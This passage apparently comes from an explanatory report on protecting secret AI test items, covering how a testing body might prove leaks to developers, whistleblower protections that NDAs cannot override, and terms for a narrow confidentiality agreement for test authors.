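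A testing body is in a better position than xAI because it can measure the model. If the model scored much higher on a former author's items than on the rest, that might persuade a judge to let the case continue. But the *Rushford* court wanted separate evidence of access, so the testing body would also need its access records and, ideally, some items that had been on the developer's servers but that the author had never opened.

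Shared mistakes are better evidence. Montgomery-Reeves mentions common errors in two works as one way to prove copying directly. A testing body could plant such errors by giving each author a slightly different false detail that does not affect the score, such as an invented rule about file names. If a developer's model later followed one author's invented rule, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. This method can detect secrets leaked from memory as well as copied ones, as long as the author remembers the false detail.

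US trade secret law generally protects a secret that someone has memorised, but a leak from memory can still be hard to prove. Luna's phone call became evidence because Rushford took notes, emailed them and was willing to testify. Jeffrey Wada also passed the PCAOB's list to a friend by phone, and prosecutors relied on people who had taken part. If a test author gives a developer useful advice in one conversation and neither of them talks about it, the testing body will probably have no evidence to show a court.

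### Reports that an NDA can't forbid

A testing body can't use an NDA to hide its own wrongdoing or a developer's. Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in force since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a form that threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter without permission, although it knew of no one the form had silenced.

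If an AI developer told investors that its model had passed a safety test, and a tester knew it had failed, the tester could tell the SEC under the rule despite a promise to keep results secret. The rule does not protect someone who gives the same information to a newspaper.

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise not to criticise it. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

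California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, limits contracts of this kind at the largest AI developers. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only developers' employees, so someone who writes tests at METR or Scale would have to rely on other laws.

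Several of those laws apply to test authors. US trade secret law gives people, including contractors, immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. If an employer's NDA omits notice of this immunity, the employer can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal act from an employee who signed it. US agencies must include a statement of whistleblowers' rights in their NDAs, and British law voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure.

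These exceptions pose little risk to secret tests. An employee who thinks a testing body lowered a pass mark to please a developer can report the change, the date and the people involved without publishing any test items. If an investigator needs to see the items, the employee can hand them over in confidence.

### What an agreement for test authors should say

A testing body's confidentiality agreement would be easier to follow and enforce if it defined confidential information more narrowly than xAI does. In 2020 a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would in effect have kept a former employee of TGS Management, a trading firm, out of that line of work. A test author is also more likely to remember a short list of forbidden subjects than a promise never to use anything they learned.

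A narrow NDA would need to contain the following terms:

- It would list the protected material by reference number: the items the author has opened, their answers and checking code, and any pass marks, test dates or parts of the blueprint the author has seen. The testing body would update the list from its access records and give the author a final copy on leaving.
- It would forbid the author to describe or paraphrase that material, or to write a training task that depends on the same unusual trick. It would give two or three examples, because "similar" is too vague on its own.
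- It would leave the author free to use general skills, public knowledge and ideas they had before they started. Authors would declare any earlier work that resembles an item, so that nobody later mistakes it for a leak.
- Each duty would end when the testing body publishes or retires the material, and the body would have to tell former authors when that happens.
- It would include an agreed description of the job for CVs and interviews. An author could then answer a recruiter's question about past work without having to improvise.
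- It would require authors to keep test material off personal devices, and to sign a statement when they leave that they have returned everything.
- It would state plainly that authors may report suspected wrongdoing to regulators, law enforcement and lawyers, without asking permission or telling the testing body.

The agreement could also set a payment for each leaked item, based on a reasonable estimate of the cost of replacing it. The testing body would still have to prove the leak, but it would not have to argue about damages. The payment should be modest, since courts can refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, and a freelancer who earned $500 for an item would be unwise to accept a liability of $100,000.

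The testing body could sign a separate contract with each developer that forbids training on the secret items, whoever supplied them, and requires the developer to record where its training tasks came from. If the items later turned up in the training data, the testing body would not have to prove that the developer had encouraged a leak, the point on which xAI's case failed. The testing body would also need a right to inspect those records, since otherwise it might never learn that the items had been used.
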